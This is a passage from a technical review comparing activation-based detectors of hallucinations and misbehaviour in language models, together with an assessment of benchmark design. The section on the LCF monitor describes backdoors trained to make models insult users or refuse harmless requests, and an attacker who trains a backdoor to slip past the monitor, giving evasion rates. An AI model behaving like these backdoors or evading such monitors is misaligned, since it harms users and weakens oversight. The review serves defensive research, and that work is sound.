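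Like semantic entropy, EigenScore can't flag an error that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues try to make such errors less consistent by limiting extreme activations in the second-to-last layer while the model writes its answers. They store the activations of 3,000 recent tokens and keep each coordinate between the 0.2nd and 99.8th percentiles of its stored values. Limiting the activations changes the model's outputs, so EigenScore then measures the spread of a slightly altered model's answers.

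Other spread measures need only one text because they compare the activations of its tokens. Let H be a matrix with one row for each of the text's m tokens, and let λᵢ now be the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. Two such measures are

hidden score = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ

matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The hidden score measures the volume that the token vectors span, so it rises when the vectors get longer. Matrix entropy depends only on how evenly the variation is divided among directions. A two-token text with eigenvalues of 8 and 2 has a hidden score of 1.39 and a matrix entropy of 0.50. Multiplying both eigenvalues by ten raises the hidden score to 3.69 but leaves the matrix entropy unchanged.

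*HaloScope* and MIND train a classifier on unlabelled material. *HaloScope* (2024) starts with a mix of true and hallucinated answers that a model produced in use. It factorises the matrix of their activations to estimate which answers belong to which group, then trains a classifier on these estimates. As with CCS, the classifier could learn a distinction other than truth if that distinction is more prominent.

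*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024) introduces MIND, which trains a small neural network on the model's activations, using examples built and labelled automatically from Wikipedia. The network can score an answer while the model is writing it. But the automatic labels depend on the Wikipedia material. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, instead trained MIND's network on examples labelled as correct or hallucinated so that the method would work across its varied tasks, which means its MIND results are for a supervised detector.

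### The path across layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how an activation changes between layers. Their monitor, LCF, is meant to catch three kinds of attack before the model writes anything:

- Backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker has trained into the model and that a trigger in the prompt sets off.
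- Jailbreaks.
- Prompt injections.

LCF reads the last token of the prompt. The change from one layer to the next,

u(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)

is what the layer's attention and MLP updates add to the residual stream. The monitor learns what these changes normally look like from 200 clean prompts, then scores a new prompt in four steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the average change from u(ℓ), divide each coordinate by its usual standard deviation, and take the length of the result. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates.
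2. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Treat the resulting list of layer scores as a new vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the average list. This time the covariance matrix includes correlations, so many small deviations can add up to a high score.
4. Block the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold that about 90% of clean prompts should pass.

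Min and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning four models with seven kinds of attack. Each attack had two versions, one that made the model insult the user and one that made it refuse harmless requests. Without LCF, the attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on average. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded with LCF and the percentage of clean prompts that LCF blocked.

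| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Clean prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4 | 12.4 |

One backdoored version of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B account for much of those models' averages. Min and colleagues consider both versions corrupted because they misbehaved on clean prompts too, so triggered and clean prompts had nearly the same layer scores. Leaving them out lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3%. The false-positive rates exceed the 10% target for every model, which would be a serious problem in a service that ordinary people use.

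To find out how much labels would help, Min and colleagues trained several classifiers on the layer scores of clean and triggered prompts from Llama-3-8B. They tested each classifier on a kind of attack that was missing from its training data. With the best one, a small neural network, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, about two fifths fewer than the 9.4% that succeeded with LCF, which uses no labels.

This comparison doesn't show how well a supervised probe would do on the full activations, because the classifier received only about one number per layer. It also covers only one model. Min and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the classifier, so it may have blocked more or fewer clean prompts than LCF. The corrupted version contributes 5.5 of LCF's 9.4 percentage points, so a better result on that version alone could explain the whole difference.

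Combining the layers makes the monitor harder to evade. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows how LCF works and trains the backdoor to keep the LCF score low. Under moderate pressure to keep the score low, LCF still blocked every triggered prompt in the three attacks tested. Under stronger pressure, between 0% and 15.5% of triggered prompts got through, compared with 35% to 98.5% for a single-layer version of the monitor. But at the strongest setting, one of the attacks got past LCF 76.5% of the time.

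A path can also run across tokens instead of layers. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACED, a detector that follows the last layer's activation while a model writes out its reasoning. It measures how far the activation moves overall, divided by the number of tokens, and how sharply the path bends. When the reasoning is correct, the activation tends to move further per token and the path tends to bend less. But TRACED is a supervised detector with geometric inputs, because it uses labels both to set the directions in which it measures the path, by comparing correct with incorrect reasoning, and to turn the two measurements into a probability.

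### What the scores respond to

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on teacher-forced responses written with known flaws. The questions asked for the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or how often a word appears in a list. Besides the hidden score and matrix entropy, the paper tested the attention score, which averages the logarithm of how strongly each token attends to itself. The table gives the AUROCs for answers with the largest numerical errors, at whichever layer worked best.

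| Score | Maths | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The hidden score works well on maths but is close to chance when the three subjects are mixed, because its typical value differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. For example, suppose right and wrong maths answers score 1 and 2, while right and wrong history answers score 5 and 6. The score separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each subject, but when the subjects are combined, every right history answer scores above every wrong maths answer, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

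Yeats and colleagues correct for this by comparing a response with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and compute the score f for each version. With f̄ and s for the average and standard deviation of these six scores, the corrected score is

f* = (f − f̄) / s

A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions in any subject. Across all three subjects, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting the smallest errors from about 0.55 to 0.96 with the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 with the attention score.

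The remedy is easy to apply to numbers, but for other answers someone has to find the words to change and suitable alternatives. The model also has to process several extra versions of every response. The corrected score probably shows which of several answers best fits the model's predictions, so it may miss a false answer that the model has learned as fact. Yeats and colleagues did not test it on answers that the model had written itself, which is a reason for caution because Lee and colleagues' hallucination direction failed on such answers.

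The three scores also respond differently to flaws other than a wrong number. Yeats and colleagues made some responses incoherent by repeating them with conflicting answers. Matrix entropy detected these perfectly, while the other two scores ranked them as less suspicious than correct responses, with AUROCs below 0.1. When the researchers cut responses short, the pattern reversed, with AUROCs of 0.39 for matrix entropy and 0.83 for the others. Yeats and colleagues think the scores are sensitive to different types of hallucination, but length may explain much of the difference. The maximum matrix entropy is log m, which grows with the number of tokens, whereas the attention score tends to be higher for short texts because the first token can attend only to itself.

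*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, May 2026) found a similar dependence on the kind of question. Du paired answerable questions with similar ones that have no answer, such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and the same question with "the largest prime number" in place of 29. He averaged each prompt's last-layer activations over its tokens and measured the angle between this vector and the average for answerable prompts of the same kind. For 50 pairs of maths questions, this angle separated answerable from unanswerable prompts with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

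For ten pairs of factual questions, such as the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71. Du rightly doesn't count this as a reliable signal. The average apparently includes the answerable prompts being tested, which brings it closer to them even if the method detects nothing. To account for this, he shuffled the labels and recomputed the average each time. In 36% to 57% of shuffles, the gap between the two groups was at least as large as the real one. For maths, this happened in fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 by his figures, so the difference there is real, although its AUROC is probably also somewhat too high. With only ten factual pairs, the test could easily have missed a weaker signal.

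It is less clear that the maths signal concerns answerability. Many of the unanswerable prompts replace a number with words. For example, "17 multiplied by 19" becomes 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths prompts were closer to the average for factual questions than to the average for maths questions. The signal was also strongest in layers 2 to 5, where unusual wording could plausibly have a large effect. Du acknowledges that he can't rule out unusual wording as an explanation.

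### Why unusual activations can be harmless and normal ones can't be trusted

If trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a larger Mahalanobis distance means a lower p(h | normal), the probability density of the activation in ordinary use. But the odds that a state is present are

P(state | h) / P(normal | h) = [p(h | state) · P(state)] / [p(h | normal) · P(normal)]

A monitor fitted only to normal examples has no estimate of p(h | state), so it can't distinguish rare activations that are evidence of the state from those that are evidence of something else. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, suppose that lying moves an activation from the average to (2, 0), while a harmless change of topic moves it to (0, 2). The monitor will flag the new topic, which is at a distance of 4, and miss the lie, which is at a distance of 1.

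EleutherAI's plots for a quirky dataset about whether a city's population exceeded a given number show how several differences can mix in this way. At a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's cases from Bob's. The direction with the next most variation separated easy questions from hard ones, and may just have tracked the size of the city. A distance that adds up deviations in all directions combines both differences.

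LCF also misses attacks that look normal in their setting. It caught every prompt injection that hid program code in an email, but on Llama-3-8B it caught only 43% when the surrounding text was about code. When Min and colleagues gave the same model harmful requests without jailbreak wording, LCF had an AUROC of 0.65. LLMScan, a supervised detector based on the model's internal processing, had 0.99, so the information was present, but LCF didn't extract it. LCF also needs clean examples from the setting where it will run, because general instructions were not a suitable baseline for emails or code.

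Factual errors are especially likely to look normal, because a question that invites a misconception can be an ordinary one. On TruthfulQA, LCF had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58 for detecting questions that the model would answer wrongly, even though Min and colleagues had calibrated it on other questions from the same dataset. The three models answered 60% to 71% of the questions wrongly. If the calibration questions were representative, the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour was therefore calibrated mostly on errors.

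Min and colleagues suggest that hallucinations don't show up before the model starts writing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes can detect uncertainty from the last token of the question. Min and colleagues also propose measuring how much the scores vary across layers instead of how far they lie from the average. On Llama-3-8B, this variation was clearly greater for questions the model got wrong, but the difference was borderline on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2-9B.

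## How is a fair benchmark of the three approaches built?

The AUROCs reported so far come from different models, questions and labels, so they can't show which family of detectors works best. Researchers have to compare the detectors on the same cases, and how they build those cases can determine the result. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that flaws in popular test sets explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations.

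### What PARALLAX did and reported

The preprint by Hussain and Kantarcioglu covers 22 methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets of labelled answers. They report that four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt, while in RAGTruth and HaluBench the model responds freely. They call the first four "teacher-forced", though the term can also cover any text that the model did not write.

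Their control for this flaw, TxtEmb, ignores activations and measures how similar the wording of the hallucinated answer is to that of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. If TxtEmb separates the cases as well as a detector does, the detector's score is not evidence that the detector reads an internal state. They also introduce a detector, DRIFT, which averages activations over the answer's tokens at four layers, takes the differences between the layers, and fits a logistic regression to them. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the only model on which they ran every method.

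| Method | Trained on labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance over ten samples | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | no | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
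| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TxtEmb | control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only supervised probes are reliable, at about 0.91 on HaluBench, and that label-free methods stay near chance there. In their table, however, several label-free methods score 0.67 or 0.68 on HaluBench, which is weak but above chance. They also state that every method falls between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. One of the paper's figures shows the text control at about 0.50 on the two "free" corpora, but the table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

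The evidence is also narrower than the number of models suggests. Only DRIFT, a variant of it, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT ran on all twelve models, and only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. The claim that methods such as MIND and HaloScope fail whatever the architecture therefore rests on one model. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88, and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56.

### The state and its label

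The corpora don't all label the same thing. TruthfulQA labels an answer by whether it is true. HaluBench labels it by whether a supplied document supports it. In *Lynx*, the paper that introduced HaluBench, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) count a wrong answer as faithful if the document contains the same error. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count even true information, such as the real name of a local officer, as a hallucination if the documents don't mention it. A detector that correctly recognises truth loses points on such cases. Niu and colleagues mark true but unsupported information separately, so researchers can leave it out.

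A detector may score low because it was designed to detect a different state from the one being tested. Semantic entropy, for example, was not designed to find errors that a model repeats consistently. Tests of lie detectors also need evidence of what the model believes, so some researchers use model organisms whose beliefs they have verified.

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect detector. When Ravi and colleagues had experts check 200 HaluBench answers, the experts agreed with the labels 94% of the time. If the other 6% are random labelling errors in a balanced set, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.94. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but on the exact words in only 78.8%, so its labels for whole responses are more reliable than its labels for single words.

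### Who wrote the scored text

A monitor has to work on responses the model generates itself (on-policy), but many benchmarks use text supplied to it (teacher-forced). *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese models, raises a similar objection to tests in which a model judges supplied text. Such tests never examine what the model writes, and they rely on the assumption that a model able to recognise false text will also write reliable text. A probe fitted on supplied text can lose its whole signal on the model's own text. Lee and colleagues found that a direction fitted on supplied answers fell to chance on the model's own answers.

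Hussain and Kantarcioglu made the same change on HaluEval by having Llama-3.3-70B write its own answers, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute the fall to the missing answer text, but the model's own errors may also be harder to detect than errors that ChatGPT made up. The new answers also needed new labels, and the paper doesn't describe how these were produced.

The papers that introduced RAGTruth and HaluBench can show whether these benchmarks test on-policy responses. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues collected one answer to each of 2,965 prompts from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. None of these is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. If the twelve models read the annotated answers, the text was teacher-forced in the ordinary sense. If they wrote new answers, the annotations describe different answers, and any detector would be expected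 to score near chance. The preprint doesn't make clear which happened, so its RAGTruth results can't support the conclusion that activations carry almost no signal on such tasks.

HaluBench is even further from free generation. Ravi and colleagues took correct answers from four question sets and had GPT-4o change some of them as little as possible to contradict the document. The remaining examples come from RAGTruth and HaluEval, with HaluEval supplying 10,000 of HaluBench's roughly 15,000 examples. Unless the 500 examples in PARALLAX were drawn selectively, about two thirds of its supposedly clean benchmark comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject as contaminated.

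HaluEval and RAGTruth can both still be used for on-policy tests. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024) has models answer HaluEval's questions themselves, then judges their answers against the corpus's right and wrong ones. RAGTruth includes answers written by Llama-2-7B, so researchers can read that model's activations on its own answers. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a later set of annotated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On-policy tests take more work because every model's answers need labels. They also make models harder to compare, since each model makes different mistakes.

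### When the label describes a different answer

When a benchmark supplies the answers, its design can make output-consistency checks fail. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) compared the approaches on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He quantised the models, storing each weight in only 4 bits to save memory, and used up to 400 examples from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, HaluEval, the FEVER collection of claims about Wikipedia content, and a synthetic set of simple facts.

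The linear probes read the last token of a supplied answer, while EigenScore and self-consistency used ten or five continuations that the models wrote from the question alone. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, compared with 0.433 to 0.529 for EigenScore and at most 0.541 for self-consistency.

The gap comes from how the data are labeled. In paired data, each question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, but a score based on continuations of the question is the same for both. If three questions have entropies of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5, the wrong answers and the correct answers get the same three scores. When each wrong answer is compared with each correct one, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the nine comparisons, lower in three and the same in three, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. It would be 0.5 even if the entropies perfectly predicted which questions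 the model would get wrong. Measured AUROCs vary around 0.5 because the samples are random.

Aiersilan rightly concludes that the result reflects the protocol and is not evidence about the methods in general. His version of self-consistency was further handicapped because it counted exact matches between free continuations of up to 64 tokens. Such continuations almost never match, so nearly every question got the same score. He also computed EigenScore at the final layer instead of the middle one that Chen and colleagues use.

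SelfCheckGPT partly avoids the mismatch because it compares the scored answer with the samples, but if the answer is supplied, it measures whether the model's samples agree with text the model didn't write. A fairer protocol has the model write an answer, labels that answer, and gives it to every detector. The probe uses the model's activations on the answer, and the consistency check compares the answer with further samples from the same prompt.

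Those samples have to vary for a consistency check to work. The appendix of *PARALLAX* gives a temperature of 0 for all generation, which would make the ten samples identical. Other parts of the paper call the samples stochastic, and the activation-variance results suggest that at least some of them did vary. Until the temperature can be confirmed from the code, the low scores for sampling methods deserve little weight.

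### What else differs between right and wrong answers

How a corpus is made often creates incidental differences between the two groups. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions and short correct answers from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT write plausible wrong answers. The instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT then chose the more plausible of two attempts. So the two groups differ in writer, style and probably length as well as in truth.

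The original HaluEval test shows a model one randomly chosen answer at a time, so the prompt with both answers is not inherent to the corpus. A detector can exploit differences in style even when it sees only one answer. Aiersilan also supplied one answer at a time, and his linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval. Even the average entropy of the first layer's attention scored between 0.866 and 0.941. He suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when the answer is correct, but the first layer has done very little processing, so length or wording seems at least as likely an explanation. SAPLMA, a similar probe, scored only 0.54 on the same corpus in PARALLAX, so the two studies must have presented the text or built the probe in very different ways.

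Other corpora also contain cues that can reveal the label. In most of HaluBench's question sets, the correct answers are the original ones and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so a detector could separate them by writing style. *HalluMix* (2025) makes hallucinated examples by pairing summaries with unrelated documents, which a detector could spot from the mismatch in topic alone.

Natural answers have this problem too. In RAGTruth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each hallucinated in about 14% of their answers, Llama-2-7B in 62% and Mistral-7B in 66%. Based on Niu and colleagues' published counts, ranking answers only by which model wrote them would give an AUROC of 0.74. Also using the task, the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues tested, would raise it to 0.84. A detector could therefore reach these scores on the full corpus without checking any claims against the documents.

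Text-only controls are meant to expose these shortcuts, but TxtEmb is a poor example of one. Its published formula gives one number per question, the similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer, which can't be used on its own to identify which of the two is wrong. The scores must involve another step that the paper doesn't describe. The formula also uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. A better control is a classifier trained only on the text, with the same labels and the same split as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues used one based on word counts to remove giveaways from their training data.

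When a text-only classifier scores well on a benchmark, a probe may be relying on the same cues, though the classifier's score doesn't prove that it is. To find out, researchers have to balance the cue or test the probe on cases where the cue suggests the wrong label. In HaluBench, they could balance it by having GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers too, without changing their meaning. Repeating the test on more models doesn't help, because they all read text with the same cues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that their best single method did about as well on HaluBench with 20 training examples as with the full set. This is consistent with an easy surface cue, though a very prominent internal signal could produce the same result.

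### Splitting the data

Both studies keep the proportion of right and wrong answers the same in the training and test data, but neither mentions keeping the two answers to a question in the same set. If a random split puts 80% of TruthfulQA's answers in the training set, then for about 80% of the test answers, the other answer to the same question is in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that memorises the label it saw with each question will then mislabel many test answers.

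This may explain why *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC as low as 0.27 for activation variance on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that models repeat popular myths confidently, so the variance is low when the answer is wrong. But the method trains a logistic regression on TruthfulQA's labels, which would have learned that low variance goes with wrong answers. If the ten samples depend only on the question, both of its answers have nearly the same variance, and a classifier that memorises the label of the one in the training set will mislabel the other. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reverse the score to get 0.73 and describe this as matching DRIFT. That reversal relies on the test labels, which aren't available in real use.

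A random split raises scores when related examples share a label and fall in both the training and test sets. Aiersilan built a synthetic dataset of 200 true and 200 false examples from 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so facts repeat and a random split will put some of them in both sets. A perfect score may therefore reflect memorization. In RAGTruth, the six answers to one prompt share their documents and often their difficulty, so they also belong in the same set.

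Shuffling the labels can detect such leaks only if researchers do it before training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffle the test labels and score an already trained probe, which gives an average AUROC of 0.5 however much the training and test data overlap. If a detector is meant to work on unfamiliar models, researchers also have to hold out whole models.

### Who chooses the layer and the threshold

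A model with 32 layers has 33 places to fit a probe, counting the input vectors. If the one with the best test score is picked, that score is partly due to luck. Aiersilan reports the best layer for each model and dataset, apparently chosen by the same scores he reports, and each test split has only 80 examples. He estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, so the choice hardly affects his main comparison, though it matters more between detectors with similar scores.

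Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they fixed DRIFT's layers, at 60% to 85% of each model's depth, before seeing any results. SAPLMA's layer was chosen by cross-validation. Either procedure is sound if it doesn't use the test data.

A fair test sets every threshold on separate data and then reports the resulting false-positive rate, as in the tests of high-stakes and cyberattack probes. To measure accuracy, Aiersilan instead uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the probes but picks the best threshold for every other method, which helps those methods. Even so, their accuracies mostly stay close to 50%, except for attention entropy.

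### Labels and computation

In PARALLAX, the supervised probes train on labelled examples from the same corpus as the test cases, while the label-free methods receive no labels. The comparison therefore reflects the value of those labels as well as the quality of the methods. A more equal test trains the probe on labels from a different corpus. Most of the probe's advantage disappeared when Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of five other corpora and tested it on HaluBench. Its AUROC was 0.725 after training on HaluEval, 0.586 after TruthfulQA, and between 0.31 and 0.35 after the other three. MIND and HaloScope, which use no labels, scored 0.67.

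These transfer figures call for some caution because DRIFT's scores vary across the paper even when the training and test data come from the same dataset. On HaluBench, it scores only 0.804 in this table but 0.915 elsewhere. On HaluEval, it scores 0.640 in this table, 0.96 elsewhere and 0.910 in a third table.

Researchers also need to state which version of a method they ran. *PARALLAX* tests IRIS using only the model's probability of answering "No" rather than "Yes" when asked to check itself, and omits the network that IRIS trains on its pseudo-labels. MIND trains on labels in OpenHalDet but on entropy-derived labels in *PARALLAX*, so its scores in the two benchmarks come from different detectors.

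The methods differ even more in computation than in labels. On Llama-3.3-70B, reading the activations takes about 10 milliseconds per prompt, and SAPLMA then adds 111 milliseconds and DRIFT 1.2 seconds. SelfCheckGPT needs ten further answers, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate take roughly ten minutes of GPU time. A benchmark can limit all methods to the same amount of computation or report accuracy at several limits. If it reports only the highest accuracy, readers can't tell whether the most accurate method needs too much computation to be practical.

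### Which metric decides

Unlike AUROC, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, depends on the share of errors in a corpus. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) recommends F1 for unbalanced data, using an example in which 90 of 100 cases are positive and a classifier labels every case positive. This classifier is useless but has an F1 of 0.95. On balanced data, labeling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.667, the same score Aiersilan reports for exact-match self-consistency on his synthetic set.

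When the state is rare, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate to be usable. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks one million exchanges, of which 0.1% are bad. It would correctly flag 900 exchanges and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
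| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 8.3% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Benchmarks rarely have a realistic share of bad cases. Most PARALLAX corpora are evenly balanced, and *HalluLens* (2025) cautions that HaluEval 2.0 may overstate how common hallucinations are because it emphasises edge cases.

Small test sets can't measure such low false-alarm rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% takes more than 3,300 harmless cases without a false alarm. The HaluBench sample in *PARALLAX* has 250, so even a result with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

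The AUROCs are uncertain too. A fifth of the RAGTruth sample is 100 cases, and on a test set that small, a detector with no information would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. Scores of 0.43 to 0.57 would then be compatible with a weak but real signal. The confidence intervals in PARALLAX are narrower than such small test sets allow and look more like those for the entire corpora, so it isn't clear how many cases each score is based on.

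### Controls to ask for

Neither study reports recall at a low false-positive rate, and neither meets all of the following conditions. A reader should expect a comparison of detectors to provide:

- the name of the model that wrote each scored answer, and a label for that exact answer
- results on the monitored model's own answers alongside any results on supplied text
- a text-only classifier with the probe's labels and split, and simple rules based on length, writer and task
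- a split that keeps all answers to one question or document together
- layers, thresholds and the direction of every score fixed without the test labels
- the labels, samples and computing time that each method used, with at least one test in which the labels come from another dataset
- recall at a stated false-positive rate, with a confidence interval and the number of harmless cases behind it

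## Which approach detects factual errors best within one model?

A supervised probe usually detects factual errors best when it is trained on a few hundred labelled answers of the kind it will check. Without such labels, or when the kind of question changes, a score based on the model's own token probabilities often does as well or better. Much of the evidence comes from *OpenHalDet*, which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Each model writes its own answers and every detector scores those same answers, which avoids the main flaw of *PARALLAX*.

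### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The main experiments use two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, the model writes one main answer and five samples at temperature 1. The pipeline stores these texts with their token probabilities and activations, and each detector uses only the data its type of access allows. GPT-4o-mini compares the main answer with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Abstentions are excluded. Supervised detectors train on 60% of each dataset, with 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

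The table averages the AUROCs over the four models. The last column gives the detector with the highest average on each task.

| Task | Black-box average | Grey-box average | White-box average | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | SAPLMA, 0.78 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | SAPLMA, 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | PRISM, 0.66 |
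| School mathematics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | MIND, 0.79 |
| Science theorems | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | MIND, 0.80 |
| Program code | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Self-evaluation, 0.68 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | MIND, 0.74 |

The three averages are close on every task, but a white-box detector scores best on seven of the eight. *OpenHalDet* concludes that more access to a model raises the best achievable score but doesn't guarantee a good one. Training on correctness labels seems to matter at least as much as access. On question answering, SAPLMA, PRISM and this version of MIND, which all train on such labels, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Three white-box detectors that don't use them (EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope) scored between 0.57 and 0.61.

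Self-evaluation, also called P(True), did best on code and nearly matched MIND on mathematics, although it needs neither labels nor extra samples. It scored only 0.55 on the multilingual questions.

Output-consistency checks did better than asking the model how confident it is. On Llama-3.2-3B, two versions of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.68 and 0.69 over all tasks, compared with 0.58 for stated confidence. But the checks did worse on the Qwen models, possibly because those models make more self-consistent errors. On question answering, the version that measures text similarity fell from 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.62 on Qwen3-8B, while SAPLMA scored 0.81 on both.

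The low scores for semantic entropy are less reliable. On mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.51, but a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.75 on the same samples, so the samples did contain useful disagreement. Long worked solutions may rarely entail each other, and semantic entropy would then count almost every one as a different answer. An entropy probe scored 0.83 on this task, which is hard to explain if the semantic entropies it was trained on were as uninformative as the 0.51 suggests.

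Sixteen of the published scores lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and none lies below 0.50, although detectors that perform at chance should fall below it about half the time. The benchmark probably reverses any detector that would score below 0.50, which requires the test labels and inflates the scores of weak detectors. On Qwen3-8B, two different probability measures also have identical scores on four tasks, so some entries may be copying errors. Neither problem would explain the large lead of the supervised probes.

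### What a probe should read

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 probe inputs under the same conditions. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Simple inputs did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Probes trained on the average activation over all layers and answer tokens had a mean AUROC of 0.83, and those trained on the last token's activation at the last layer had 0.82.

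The lookback ratio also scored 0.82. It measures how much each attention head looks at the prompt compared with the answer written so far. With A_prompt and A_answer for the average attention that a head gives to a token in each part,

R = A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer)

and the probe receives one such ratio per head. A much more compressed input, internal variance, scored 0.76. It consists of only three numbers:

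- The circular variance, which measures how much the direction of the activation differs between layers.
- The log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the layers. This is the EigenScore formula applied to the layers of one answer instead of several answers.
- The average entropy of the model's token probabilities.

With u(ℓ) for the answer's average activation at layer ℓ, rescaled to length 1, and n for the number of layers, the circular variance is

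V = 1 − ‖(1/n) Σ u(ℓ)‖

It is 0 if the activation points in the same direction at every layer. For two layers with perpendicular activations, it is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. These measures describe activation geometry, but training the probe to weight them requires correctness labels.

The ranking changed when Srey and colleagues tested the probes on datasets not used to train them. The table gives average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B, first on another dataset of the same type and then on a different type of question.

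| Input to the probe | Other dataset, same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average activation | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last activation | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on trivia questions could still find errors in answers to science questions. Changing the format to multiple choice removed most of the signal from the lookback ratio and the raw activations, but almost none from internal variance. This may be because the internal variance probe has only three weights, so it can learn few of a dataset's peculiarities.

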